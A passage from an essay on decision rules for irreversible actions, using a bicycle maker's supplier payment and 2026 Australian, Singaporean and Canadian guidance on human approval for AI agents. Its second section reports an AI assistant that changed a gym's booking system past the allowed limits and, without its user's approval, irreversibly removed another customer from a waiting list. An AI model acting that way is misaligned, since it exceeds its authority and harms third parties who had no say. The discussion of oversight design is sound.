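When $500,000 is at stake, giving each of three accountants a veto does worse than relying on one accountant, because the three turn away 27% of sound suppliers. When $5 million is at stake, the veto is the best rule in the table, and relying on one accountant is worse than refusing at once. A firm that requires three signatures for every irreversible action will therefore turn down too many good small ones. If the accountants tend to miss the same problems, both joint rules will miss more failing suppliers than calculated here.

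### Who decides and who bears the loss

All these calculations assume that the bicycle maker bears its own losses. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government cybersecurity agency, drew attention to a case in which someone else bore the loss. ABC News had reported that an AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval and couldn't put the customer back.

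People who bear only part of a loss have less reason to be careful. Suppose that if the aluminium supplier fails, $450,000 of the $500,000 loss falls on customers who have paid deposits for bicycles, and only $50,000 on the firm. For the firm alone, paying now is worth $85,000 and waiting for one accountant's review is worth $70,000, so it skips the review. For the firm and its customers together, the review is still better, because waiting for it is worth $61,000 and paying now is worth $40,000. The firm would choose correctly if it had to cover the customers' losses, for instance by keeping their deposits in a separate account. Otherwise the customers need a say in the decision. Bostrom and colleagues similarly consider whether a vote should include everyone an action affects, as well as those able to carry it out.

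Official guidance on agents is clearest about who should decide. In guidance published with partner agencies in May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate recommends that a system's designers or operators decide when an action needs human approval, and never leave this to the agent. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, recommends human approval for irreversible actions, such as permanent deletions, messages and payments. It adds that users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have, so that an employee who may not spend $500,000 can't get around the limit by asking an agent to do it.

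Some actions are better kept from agents altogether. IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company, sorted its internal IT requests by severity, by whether people could undo the action, and by whether a person could realistically review each step. Dayos's agent handles the easiest 60% alone and needs an engineer's approval for the next 30%. It doesn't handle the last 10%, which includes changes to security and permissions. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* tells departments to have lawyers identify uses where an agent would be inappropriate because nobody could fully undo its actions.

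The guidance offers less to the people who bear the loss. IMDA holds that organisations remain accountable for the agents they deploy, and advises them to set out their suppliers' and their own obligations in contracts and decide whether they can accept the remaining risk. The Canadian guide places final accountability on a named human owner and calls for a designated delegate when that person is away. This makes it harder to blame the software. But a named official who can explain a $500,000 mistake will rarely be able to repay it, and a contract between a gym and its software supplier doesn't by itself compensate the customer who lost a place in the queue. An organisation can accept a risk only for itself, so if outsiders would bear the loss, it should arrange their compensation before the agent acts.

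The Australian agency and its partners also recommend that agents stop by default and refer uncertain cases to a person. This works for the aluminium payment, because no money should leave the account if the director doesn't reply. But stopping in the liver case amounts to refusing the organ, so the hospital has to settle in advance which second surgeon may decide, and what the agent should do if neither surgeon answers within the half hour.
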